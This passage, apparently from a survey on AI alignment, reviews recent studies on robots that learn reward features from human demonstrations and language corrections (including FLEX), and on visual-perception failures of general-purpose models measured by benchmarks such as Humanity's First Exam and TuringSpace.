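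Their method uses the fact that people tend to keep a feature steady when they attend to it. The robot measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with simulated behaviour that either pursues or ignores the feature. It then names the neglected features ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations. Finally, it weights each set of demonstrations more heavily for the features the person was attending to at the time.

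In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demonstrations without guidance reduced it by 0.018, and watching the robot perform first was no better, reducing it by 0.016. The differences were statistically significant but small. The experimenters had told participants all four goals of the task, and every explanation named the right feature, so the study tested whether explanations direct people's attention, not whether the robot can identify the right feature.

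The robot can ask only about features on its list. In some of the simulations, a language model had also removed the features that a typical person would consider irrelevant. This saves people from pointless questions, but the robot might never ask someone about an unusual concern.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that lets people correct a robot's incomplete list of features in words. FLEX uses a language model to add missing features, broaden narrow ones and remove irrelevant ones. After someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it might add distance to the laptop, broaden this to distance to any electronics, and remove distance to a wooden bowl.

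In seven navigation scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1, where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 the worst. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that started with a long list of features and could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. In a separate study, 12 people typed their own corrections and rated FLEX significantly higher than both methods for understanding what they meant. However, the experimenters had assigned them their preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

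FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, and the paper acknowledges that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. The failure is more serious when features are removed. If the wooden bowl is an heirloom, the model will probably still class it as irrelevant, and the robot's objective will no longer refer to it. The owner can correct this with another sentence, but may not think to mention the bowl until the robot has knocked it over.

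### Perception in general-purpose models

Current general-purpose models learn most of their encoding of an image, so a failure of visual perception could arise at several stages. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks.

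The data-processing inequality suggests one explanation. The model reasons from its encoding of the image, so if the encoding has lost the steam, longer reasoning can't recover it. But the best five models also scored 100% on a measure that counts a question as correct if any of several attempts succeeds. Some questions, such as one that asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, are very hard to answer by luck. For these questions, the encoding must sometimes have kept the necessary detail, and the model failed to use it reliably. In the terms used for the warehouse robot, V_Z may be high while the policy falls short of it.

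Comparing models that receive the same images helps separate the effects of inputs from those of learning. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on the kind of visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, with perception errors making up 39 of Gemini's 56 additional failures. Astra's better result shows that the screenshots often contained enough information to avoid the error. Perception still caused 85 of 129 failures in tasks that showed a new screenshot after every action, so further observations did not solve the problem.

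Some weaknesses are common to many models. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), every model failed 61.8% of the counting questions, and models that were stronger overall were not always better at particular visual skills. The shared failures might come from similar training or architectures, but we can't tell which from the scores alone. In the announcement *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reports that frontier models made significant progress on the exam in the previous six months, so at least some of the earlier errors were not a permanent limit.

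In everyday use, the share of errors caused by perception may differ from 73%. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong, and they chose questions for which a failure would look absurd.

The exam also measures only whether answers are correct, which is one part of outcome alignment, and it doesn't test intent. Miscounting the mugs matters if someone is about to pick up a hot one, but otherwise it may do no harm. A perfect score also wouldn't show what a model would do with what it saw. The robot with the mixed-up labels, for example, smashed every fragile crate once it had a perfect scanner. Some facts that people care about aren't in the image at all. Of two identical photographs, one might show a person who agreed to pose and the other a person who didn't, and no improvement in vision would help a model tell which was which.
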